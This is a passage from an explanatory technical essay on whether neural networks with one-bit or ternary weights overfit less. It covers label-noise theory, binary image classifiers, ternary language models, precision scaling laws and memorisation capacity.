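Using this construction, Harel and colleagues proved how memorising flipped labels affects test error. They considered two ways of choosing a network that fits every training label, including the flipped ones. The first is to take the network with the fewest weights for its depth, and the second is to draw at random from all the weight settings of a given wide network that fit the labels. In both cases, if the flips are independent of the inputs, the expected test error approaches 2e(1 − e) as the number of training examples grows.

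To interpret the formula, suppose the learned network and the noisy labels each disagree with the teacher, independently, on a share e of new inputs. The network's answer matches a new noisy label if neither or both disagree with the teacher. It fails to match if only one does, which happens with probability e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e).

For e = 0.1, the test error is 0.18, and the best possible error is 0.10 because no predictor can anticipate random flips. Measured against the teacher's correct labels, the network is wrong on 0.10 of new inputs, while a network that had learned the teacher exactly would make no errors. Memorising the noise therefore makes the network wrong on new inputs as often as the training labels were wrong.

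The tables show why the rates match. A table whose entries are 1 at rate h matches the training flips with probability about (hᵉ(1 − h)^(1−e))ᴺ. This is highest at h = e, so the tables most likely to match the training flips also contain flips at rate e elsewhere. Harel and colleagues' formal proof compares two bounds on how much information the network can hold about its training set. One comes from the network's size or the chance that a random setting of its parameters fits that set, and the other comes from the network's test error.

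For label flips that depend on the input, Harel and colleagues could prove only a weaker upper limit on the error, 1 − 2^(−H(e)). The limit follows from a counting argument. A function with a higher error is so unlikely to fit all N examples that, among 2^(N×H(e)) functions, none with such an error is expected to do so.

| Share of labels flipped | Best possible test error | Test error after fitting independent flips | Upper limit if flips depend on the input |
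|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 27.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 39.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 42% | 45.7% |

Researchers call overfitting benign if the test error stays at the best possible value, catastrophic if it rises to the level of guessing, and tempered if it ends up in between. Overfitting is tempered for the binary networks in this theorem. It is also tempered for a predictor that copies the label of the nearest training example. With independent flips, that predictor's error also approaches 2e(1 − e), because it is wrong when exactly one of the copied label and the test label has flipped. Harel and colleagues point out that experiments on ordinary networks show a similar pattern. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that memorising noise raises test error less in binary networks than in full-precision ones.

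### Where the theorem applies

The result requires the number of training examples to be much larger than d² log d, where d is the number of bits in each input. For MNIST-sized inputs of 784 bits, d² log d is about 5.9 million, a hundred times the size of MNIST. Adding a first layer with ternary weights lowers this threshold to about d^1.5 log d, or roughly 210,000. The number of examples must also be small enough that inputs rarely repeat, because a network cannot fit two identical inputs with different labels. If all inputs are equally likely, this means well below 2^(d/2) examples.

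The networks must have at least 16 layers, each wider than N^(3/4) units, where N is the number of examples. With 60,000 examples, N^(3/4) is about 3,800, and 16 layers of that width have about 61,000 units. The error term for random networks grows with the ratio of units to examples, so at this size it exceeds 1 and the theorem no longer guarantees anything for them. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these sizes may be impractical for real datasets. The theorem does allow many times more weights than examples, which ordinary counting arguments do not.

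Their guarantee for input-dependent noise weakens if the weights have more possible values. With Q values, the upper limit becomes 1 − Q^(−H(e)).

| Weight values | Upper limit with 10% of labels flipped | Largest share of flips for which the limit is below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 40.3% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 47.8% | 11.0% |
| 16 (4 bits) | 72.8% | 4.2% |
| 65,536 (16 bits) | 99.4% | 0.7% |

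The apparent protection against noise from one-bit weights in the table mainly reflects how Harel and colleagues built their memorising network. Their construction uses the same number of weights whatever the precision, so each extra bit increases the number of possible networks without making the network smaller. A weight with 16 values could in principle store four bits of the list of flips. If a construction achieved that, the network would need a quarter as many weights, and the limit would return to 27.8%. Harel and colleagues leave this for future work. For now, one-bit weights make the proof easier because the number of weights equals the number of bits.

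### What one bit does limit

Networks with one-bit weights can memorise noise, but only a limited amount. A network with B bits of weights and thresholds has only 2ᴮ settings, so the chance that any of them fits N random two-way labels is at most 2^(B−N). A network with many fewer bits than labels therefore almost certainly cannot memorise them, whatever its architecture or training method. For a full-precision network of the same shape, with 16-bit or 32-bit weights, the limit is 16 or 32 times as high.

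Whether the limit matters depends on the size of the dataset. An 18-layer residual network, a common design for image classification, has about 11.2 million weights between its first and last layers, which hold 11.2 million bits if they are binary. That is 67 times the roughly 166,000 bits in random ten-way labels for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Random labels for ImageNet contain about 12.8 million bits, slightly more than the binary weights can hold. But designers usually keep the last layer at full precision, and its half a million weights add about 16 million bits.

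In practice, training is likely to use those bits far less efficiently than the best constructions. Ordinary networks can fit pure noise, and *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) showed that they also fit CIFAR-10 perfectly when only some of the labels are wrong. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) estimated how many adjustable numbers a full-precision network needs to fit noise, by letting training move the weights in only a limited number of directions. Fitting 50,000 shuffled MNIST labels with 90% accuracy took about 190,000 numbers, or 3.8 per label. At 32 bits each, that is about 122 bits per label, whereas in theory about 2.5 are enough. The number per label was even higher for smaller training sets.

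Such estimates do not carry over directly to binary networks, since memorising may not require all 32 bits of each parameter. But if a binary network also needed 122 bits per label, storing MNIST's 60,000 labels would take about 7.3 million weights, nine times as many as Raj and colleagues' main MNIST network had. That could explain why the binary network in their shuffled-label test did not fit the noise, even if nothing prevents binary networks from doing so in principle. Theirs seems to be the only published test of random labels on a binary network, so nobody has yet shown how much of their theoretical capacity binary networks can reach through training.

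## Whether one-bit networks do better on new data in practice

The gap between training and test accuracy also narrows when a network learns less, so the practical test of a binary network is its accuracy on new data. Whether it does better depends on which full-precision network it is compared with.

### Three fair comparisons

If researchers compare a binary network with a full-precision network of the same architecture, only the precision differs. The binary network can do better on new data only if training leads the full-precision network to a function that does worse on that data, so a better result for the binary network would be good evidence that binarisation reduces overfitting. A worse result is less informative, because the binary network has only 1/16 or 1/32 of the full-precision network's storage.

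A designer with a fixed amount of memory cares more about how networks compare when they use the same total number of bits. A binary network can then have 16 times as many weights as a 16-bit one, which makes it about four times as wide. It may do better on new data because of that extra width, even if the 16-bit network does not overfit at all.

Researchers can also widen the binary network, or stop training the full-precision one early, so that both have the same training error. Any remaining difference on new data then comes from which patterns the networks learned.

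These invented accuracies show how the three comparisons can disagree.

| Network | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 95% | 75% |
| 16-bit, stopped early | 85% | 76% |
| Binary, same width | 85% | 74% |
| Binary, four times as wide | 95% | 77% |

The binary network's test accuracy is one point lower than the full-precision network's when both have the same architecture, and two points higher when both use the same number of bits. When both are trained to the same training accuracy, the binary network's test accuracy is two points lower if training stops at 85% and two points higher if it reaches 95%.

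The choice of baseline can affect the result of a comparison even when the number of parameters is fixed. In *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict*, Veldanda (2026) trained tiny language models with about 60,000 parameters on 16 million bytes of children's stories. Among full-precision transformers of nearly equal size, the deepest and narrowest had a validation loss of 3.477 and the shallowest and widest 2.835 (lower is better). A model with ternary weights and a different design scored 3.290, so it would appear better than full precision when compared with the first transformer and clearly worse when compared with the second. With 130 million bytes of training data, the shallowest transformer was the worst of the three he tested.

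### Image classification

In 2016, Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv reported that their binary network misclassified 10.15% of CIFAR-10 test images. The full-precision error rates they listed for comparison ranged from 9.78% to 11.68%. They noted that their network had not overfitted the training set and suggested that a larger one might do better.

On ImageNet, the 2016 method did far worse than a full-precision network. *Expanding-and-Shrinking Binary Neural Networks* (2025) lists accuracies for binary versions of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network. The 2016 method reached 42.2%, XNOR-Net 51.2%, Bi-Real Net 56.4%, and ReActNet, a 2020 design, 65.9%. The full-precision ResNet-18 reaches 69.6%.

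In *Join the High Accuracy Club on ImageNet* (2022), Guo, Bethge and colleagues cut the difference to 1.2 points with an 18-layer version of their BNext design, which reached 68.4%. The architectures being compared are not quite the same, since BNext adds modules that rescale each layer's output. BNext also learned to reproduce the predictions of a trained full-precision 34-layer network, a method called distillation.

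BNext-L, the largest BNext network, was the first binary network to pass 80%, reaching 80.57%. The table compares it with full-precision networks of similar storage size.

| Network | Storage | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full-precision | 44.6 MB | 69.6% |
| BNext-L, non-binary parts at 4 or 8 bits | 47.6 MB | 80.4% |
| ResNet-50, full-precision | 97.5 MB | 76.0% |
| Swin-T, full-precision | 106.0 MB | 81.3% |
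| BNext-L | 106.1 MB | 80.6% |
| ConvNext-T, full-precision | 114.3 MB | 82.5% |

BNext-L beats the older ResNets by a wide margin and trails newer designs of similar size by one or two points. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 date from 2015, so much of the margin over them reflects seven years of better architecture and training. ConvNext-T is also BNext-L's main teacher, so part of BNext-L's accuracy comes from a more accurate full-precision network.

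Guo and colleagues compressed only the non-binary parts of the network, which shrank its 106 MB file by 58.5 MB. Weights that were not binary therefore took up more than half of the original file.

Newer papers have improved smaller networks. *Expanding-and-Shrinking Binary Neural Networks* raised the accuracy of a small BNext from 72.4% to 75.2% and of an 18-layer ReActNet from 65.9% to 68.0%. In *SURGE* (2026), a better substitute for the sign function's gradient made an 18-layer network 0.6 points more accurate than its closest competitor. Standard designs still perform poorly when binarised without such adjustments. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five common ImageNet architectures at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 bits, and all five did badly at one bit.

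The method behind the 2025 improvement also bears on whether limited capacity helps. Each layer computes fewer distinct outputs and copies each one several times. Each copy has its own normalisation, and so its own threshold, before the sign function. Together, the copies carry more information about the sum than a single bit would, as in the construction with several thresholds described earlier. The number of binary weights stays the same because the number of inputs to the layer grows by the same factor as the number of distinct outputs shrinks.

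Relieving the shortage of activation bits raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for every method tested, whereas it should have lowered accuracy if the shortage helped on new data. For the 20-layer version of Bi-Real Net, a factor of 4 raised accuracy from 81.4% to 83.8%, and also splitting each layer into groups raised it to 85.9%. The gains were between 1.4 and 4.5 points for this narrow 20-layer network but between 0.3 and 1.4 for the much wider 18-layer one, as expected if the narrow network was more short of capacity. With a factor of 16 and no groups, accuracy fell to 80.2% because too few distinct outputs remained.

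### Recipes with less regularisation

Many training recipes for binary networks weaken or remove weight decay. Hubara, Soudry and El-Yaniv used none. Guo and colleagues set it to 10⁻³ for the non-binary weights and 10⁻⁸ for the binary ones. These choices are not clear evidence that binary networks underfit, because there is another reason for them.

Tang, Hua and Wang (2017), in *How to Train a Compact Binary Neural Network with High Accuracy?*, argued that weight decay conflicts with binary weights because it pulls latent weights toward zero, where rounding changes them most and small gradients can flip their signs. In their experiments, the training loss fluctuated heavily or failed to settle with weight decay, and became smooth when they replaced it with a penalty proportional to 1 − w², which pushes each latent weight toward −1 or +1. The size of a latent weight does not affect the network's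 output, so weight decay on latent weights does not simplify the learned function in the usual way, and better training without it is only weak evidence of underfitting.

Other changes show more directly that poor training limited the accuracy of binary networks. Tang and colleagues found that with a learning rate of 0.01, nearly a thousand times as many weights changed sign in a binary network as in a full-precision one. Lowering the rate to 0.0001 raised ImageNet accuracy from 20.9% to 36.4% without changing which functions the network could represent.

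Ding, Chin and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Activation Distribution for Training Binarized Deep Networks*, added a penalty on the sums that enter each sign function. If nearly all of a unit's sums have the same sign, the unit outputs a constant. If the sums are too large, the straight-through estimator returns zero, and if they are all small, it approximates the gradient poorly. The penalty discourages all three. It raised the ImageNet accuracy of a binary version of AlexNet, an older image network, from 36.1% to 41.3%, and that of a wider version from 48.3% to 53.8%. They call the penalty regularisation, but its purpose is to help the network learn rather than to constrain it.

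Moderate use of ordinary regularisation also helps binary networks. Guo and colleagues tested ways of altering the training images on a small BNext that reached 65.0% accuracy without them. Random distortions of colour and shape added 2.5 points, and blending pairs of images added 0.8. Applying both added 1.5, less than the distortions alone. Pasting a piece of one image into another lowered accuracy by 0.5 points, and including several altered copies of each image in the same batch lowered it by 11.3. The losses hint at limited capacity, since a network with spare capacity should cope better with harder training data, but the gains show that the network was still overfitting.

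### Reports of instability and overfitting

In *Binary Ensemble Neural Network*, Zhu, Dong and Su (2018) reported "much more severe overfitting effects" in binary networks than in real-valued ones. They suspected that the cause was sensitivity to small changes in the input, since a sensitive network may give different answers for a training example and a test example that closely resembles it.

Their analysis of a single unit shows why binary activations could have this effect. Suppose each input x comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, and noise with variance 0.01 is added to it. In a full-precision unit, the average squared change in the input is 0.01. In a unit that reads only the sign of x, the input changes only if the noise carries x across zero. This happens with probability arctan(0.1)/π, or about 3.2%, and changes the input by 2 each time. The average squared change is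 four times that probability, or about 0.127, which is nearly 13 times as large as in the full-precision unit. The ratio grows as the noise shrinks, because the probability of a flip falls in proportion to the noise's standard deviation, while the squared change in a real-valued input falls in proportion to its variance.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 agreed with this. Noise in the images changed the outputs of binary networks more than those of full-precision ones, both with random weights and after training. Using more bits for the activations greatly reduced this sensitivity, but using more bits for the weights reduced it only a little. The binary networks' test accuracy also kept fluctuating between passes through the data, even after 300. Accuracy was steady only in networks with at least four bits for both weights and activations. These experiments measured sensitivity and instability, which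 may cause overfitting but are not the same as a wide generalisation gap.

Zhu and colleagues reduced both problems by combining several binary networks. In one version, called boosting, the training of each new network emphasizes the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Four boosted binary networks were more accurate than a single full-precision network with the same connections, though four one-bit weights take an eighth of the storage of one 32-bit weight. But the benefit came from averaging away errors that a single binary network makes, so it does not support the claim that a single binary network overfits less.

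BNext is the clearest case of a binary network overfitting a large dataset. Guo and colleagues trained the smallest BNext model on ImageNet using standard distillation with different teachers.

| Teacher | Teacher's test accuracy | Student's training accuracy | Student's test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.6% | 65.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.5% | 72.2% | 71.3% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 79.3% | 73.9% | 70.6% |
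| ConvNext-B | 84.1% | 75.2% | 69.7% |

Without a teacher, the binary network had a gap of 11.6 points. The least accurate teacher in the table produced the most accurate student, and students that fitted the training data better did worse on new data. The same thing happened with BNext-L. With standard distillation from ConvNext-T, its training accuracy was 80.2% when its test accuracy reached 78%. With Guo and colleagues' revised method, its training accuracy was almost four points lower at the same test accuracy.

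The revised method adds weaker teachers alongside the strong one and, for the larger networks, replaces them with stronger ones as training proceeds. Guo and colleagues report that BNext fits the training data well enough to overfit slightly, which earlier binary networks could not do. This is consistent with the view that a binary network overfits like any other once its design and training let it learn enough. However, some of the memorising may happen in the non-binary weights, which take up at least 8 of the smallest network's 13.3 MB.

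The 18-layer binary network BNext fits small datasets almost perfectly, with training accuracies of 99.99% on CIFAR-10 and 99.97% on CIFAR-100. Its average test accuracies are 93.6% and 72.2%. A full-precision ResNet-18 reaches 94.8% on CIFAR-10's test images, 1.2 points higher. Underfitting cannot explain this gap, because BNext fits the training images almost perfectly. Of these results, this is the closest to a comparison at equal training error.

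### Language models with one-bit and ternary weights

BitNet and its successor, BitNet b1.58, are language models trained with low-bit weights from the start. BitNet used weights of −1 and +1, and BitNet b1.58 added 0 as a third value.

*TernaryLM* makes the strongest claim that ternary weights prevent overfitting in a language model. Its 132-million-parameter model trained for 15 passes over 12.9 million tokens (word fragments), conditions in which a large model can easily overfit. An otherwise identical full-precision model had the same training. The table gives the perplexity of both models (lower is better).

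| Model | Training perplexity | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full-precision | 8.1 | 28.3 |
| Ternary weights | 55.7 | 58.4 |

The full-precision model predicted new text much better than the ternary model, with half the perplexity, even though it overfitted badly. Its training and validation scores differ by a factor of 3.5, while the ternary model's are almost equal. The researchers conclude from this that ternary weights act as an implicit regulariser and prevent overfitting.

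Veldanda compared models of different precisions that were trained on no text more than once, so memorising particular passages could not have affected the result much. The table gives the increase in validation loss caused by ternary weights, averaged over three runs.

| Design | After 16 million bytes | After 130 million bytes |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer | 20.8% | 5.3% |
| Three-layer transformer | 19.5% | 8.6% |
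| Mixed design with three types of layer | 17.2% | 19.5% |
| Recurrent design | 24.9% | 28.1% |

Ternary weights raised the loss in every case. More data narrowed the difference for transformers but not for the other two architectures. Veldanda cautions that the transformers kept 11% to 22% of their parameters at full precision, much more than the others did, so architecture may not explain the contrast.

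Part of the loss also comes from how the networks are trained. Veldanda reports that the ParetoQ project, with models of 125 million to 8 billion parameters, got better results by spending about 90% of training at full precision before switching to low-bit weights. This schedule also beat purely ternary training in Veldanda's tiny models, but only when the learning rate in the ternary phase was about ten times the peak rate of the first phase. At a conventional rate, it was 15.3% worse.

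Vendors usually report how much of the original model's performance a compressed model retains. PrismML claims that Ternary Bonsai 2 27B, at 5.9 GB, retains 98.2% of the performance of its full-precision counterpart. Such averages depend on the choice of tests. Even if accurate, a figure below 100% means that the compressed model did worse overall. The scores of converted models like this one are also weak evidence about overfitting.

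### Scaling laws for precision

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a language model's loss from its size and training data. A common form is

L = A N^(−α) + B D^(−β) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no amount of either can remove. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted a version that includes precision, using more than 465 training runs. In their law, training at P bits acts like a reduction in the number of parameters, from N to

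(1 − e^(−P/γ))³ N,

where γ is a fitted constant. At P = γ, the model performs as if it had about 25% of its parameters. At 2γ it has about 65%, and at 4γ about 95%.

At a fixed bit budget, lowering P allows more parameters but makes each one less effective. The number of parameters is the budget divided by P, so the best precision maximises (1 − e^(−P/γ))³/P, which happens when P is about 1.9γ. One-bit weights would therefore be the best use of storage only if γ were about half a bit. Kumar and colleagues find that training larger models at lower precision may make the best use of computing power, but their formula does not imply that lower precision is always better.

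*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compares eight such laws, including its own. In all of them, lower precision either shrinks the effective amount of parameters or data or adds a penalty to the loss. None has a term that would let lower precision improve predictions by reducing overfitting. That is reasonable for large language models, which usually train on far more text than they could memorise, but it means these laws cannot settle what happens when data is scarce.

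Kim and colleagues also found an error that extra data does not remove. In their example, a single weight has the loss (w − ¼)², and the forward pass rounds its latent value to the nearest whole number. The best rounded weight is 0, with a loss of 1/16. But at 0 the gradient is −½, which pushes the latent weight up until it rounds to 1. There the gradient is 1.5, which pushes it back down. Each step down is three times as large as a step up, so the rounded weight is 0 for three steps out of four and 1 for the fourth. The average loss is (3 × 1/16 + 9/16)/4 = 3/16, three times the best possible, and smaller steps do not reduce it. One-bit weights are spaced even further apart, so the same flipping could raise their loss more.

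Their experiments used 4-, 8- and 16-bit formats. For a model with 430 million parameters, the best complete 4-bit recipe raised the validation loss by about 1%, from 3.245 to 3.280. Their law predicts that the best precision rises with the computing budget. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reached the same conclusion and found that, at low precision, adding training data eventually makes a model worse. Kumar and colleagues found a similar effect when precision is reduced only after training. Neither finding covers one-bit weights directly. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes current understanding of low-precision scaling as mostly empirical.

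### How much each parameter memorises

How much a one-bit limit could reduce memorisation depends on how much ordinary parameters memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. They measured memorisation as the known information content of the data minus the number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. As they enlarged the dataset, this amount rose until it reached a limit, the model's capacity.

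The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision and 3.83 at 32-bit. Doubling the precision added only about a third of a bit, and most of the bits in an ordinary weight do not store memorised data. A one-bit weight can store at most one bit, so binarising a network of fixed design would cut its memorisation capacity by a factor of at least 3.5, not 16 or 32. At a fixed bit budget, a binary network could in theory memorise more, because sixteen binary weights could store 16 bits, against 3.51 for the single 16-bit weight they replace. Training may not reach that limit, however, and Morris and colleagues compared only 16- and 32-bit precision.

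TernaryLM's small gap between training and validation perplexity probably did not come from a lack of capacity. The full-precision version's training and validation perplexities differ by log₂(28.3/8.1), or about 1.8 bits per token. Over 12.9 million tokens, that is roughly 23 million bits, a crude measure of what it had memorised. The ternary model has about 85 million ternary weights, which can store up to 135 million bits, and it also has 47 million full-precision parameters. It therefore had enough capacity to memorise as much as the full-precision model, but did not do so during training. It also failed to learn general patterns that the full-precision model learned.

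The largest language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training data, so binarisation can prevent little memorisation. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one part in 1,900. In their experiments with real text, models memorised until their capacity was full and then began to learn reusable patterns. Test loss could get worse near the point where the data first exceeded the model's capacity. Lower precision would move that point to a smaller dataset, so binarisation might help or hurt near it, depending on the amount of data.

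### When less memorisation helps

A method that reliably reduces memorisation does not always improve accuracy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each training image a second, fixed random label and added an output layer to predict it from the features the network had learned for its ordinary task. The image does not determine its random label, so the extra layer can succeed only if the features identify individual training images. For a transformer trained on ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly by the end of training.

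They then trained the rest of the network to make the random labels unpredictable. On the full ImageNet dataset, the network fitted its training images less closely, and its test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The improvement disappeared when Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels on every pass, making them impossible to learn. It therefore came from reduced memorisation, not from a side effect of the penalty.

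On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy in both a transformer and a convolutional network. It also did not help on small subsets of ImageNet, although networks trained on those subsets memorised more. But when Becker and colleagues gave some of the ImageNet training images wrong labels, the penalty improved test accuracy substantially.

They suggest that memorising helps when a dataset has few examples of each kind, but that memorising wrong labels does not. A network that has memorised an unusual training image can correctly label a new image that resembles it. In a version of ImageNet with very few images for some classes, the penalty left the network unable to recognise those classes.

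When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only to the last layer, earlier layers memorised more. When they applied it to all 12 transformer blocks, memorisation fell throughout the network, but test accuracy did not improve. Parsimonious representations may therefore help only in the final layer, because features that identify individual images seem to be useful in earlier ones.

The networks in this study were not binary. But if binarisation helps by limiting memorisation, it should help on datasets with many examples per class or many wrong labels, not on small, clean ones, where people most often expect a regulariser to help.

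### Data sizes and label noise

The evidence for binary networks on small datasets is mixed. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) compares four kinds of small network trained on 128 to 512 examples and scores them by the share of output bits they predict correctly on new data.

| Weights | Activation | Test accuracy, 128 examples | Test accuracy, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Binary | 69.2% | 84.8% |
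| Real | tanh | 72.7% | 78.6% |

The tanh network fitted every training set exactly, while the network with binary activations did not. With 512 training examples, the network with binary activations was still six percentage points more accurate on new data, so this one-bit restriction helped. The benefit disappeared when the weights were binary. Test accuracy then stayed between 66.3% and 67.6% with binary activations, and more examples did not improve it. With binary weights and the activation max(0, s), it was between 66.8% and 71.5%. These results come from one kind of task, and the tanh network was more accurate with 128 examples.

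On the 90 datasets described earlier, each with fewer than 5,000 examples, binary weights narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy but did not reliably change test accuracy. The other positive results come from BinaryConnect, whose deterministic binary weights slightly lowered test error on CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images) and SVHN (604,000) against a baseline with no regulariser. The 18-layer BNext, which also has binary activations, is less accurate on CIFAR-10 than a well-trained full-precision network. On ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the binary networks are less accurate than full-precision networks of the same basic design.

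None of these comparisons between binary and full-precision networks varied the share of wrong labels, so they do not show at what noise level, if any, binarisation improves accuracy. Becker and colleagues' results suggest that label noise is where to expect an improvement.
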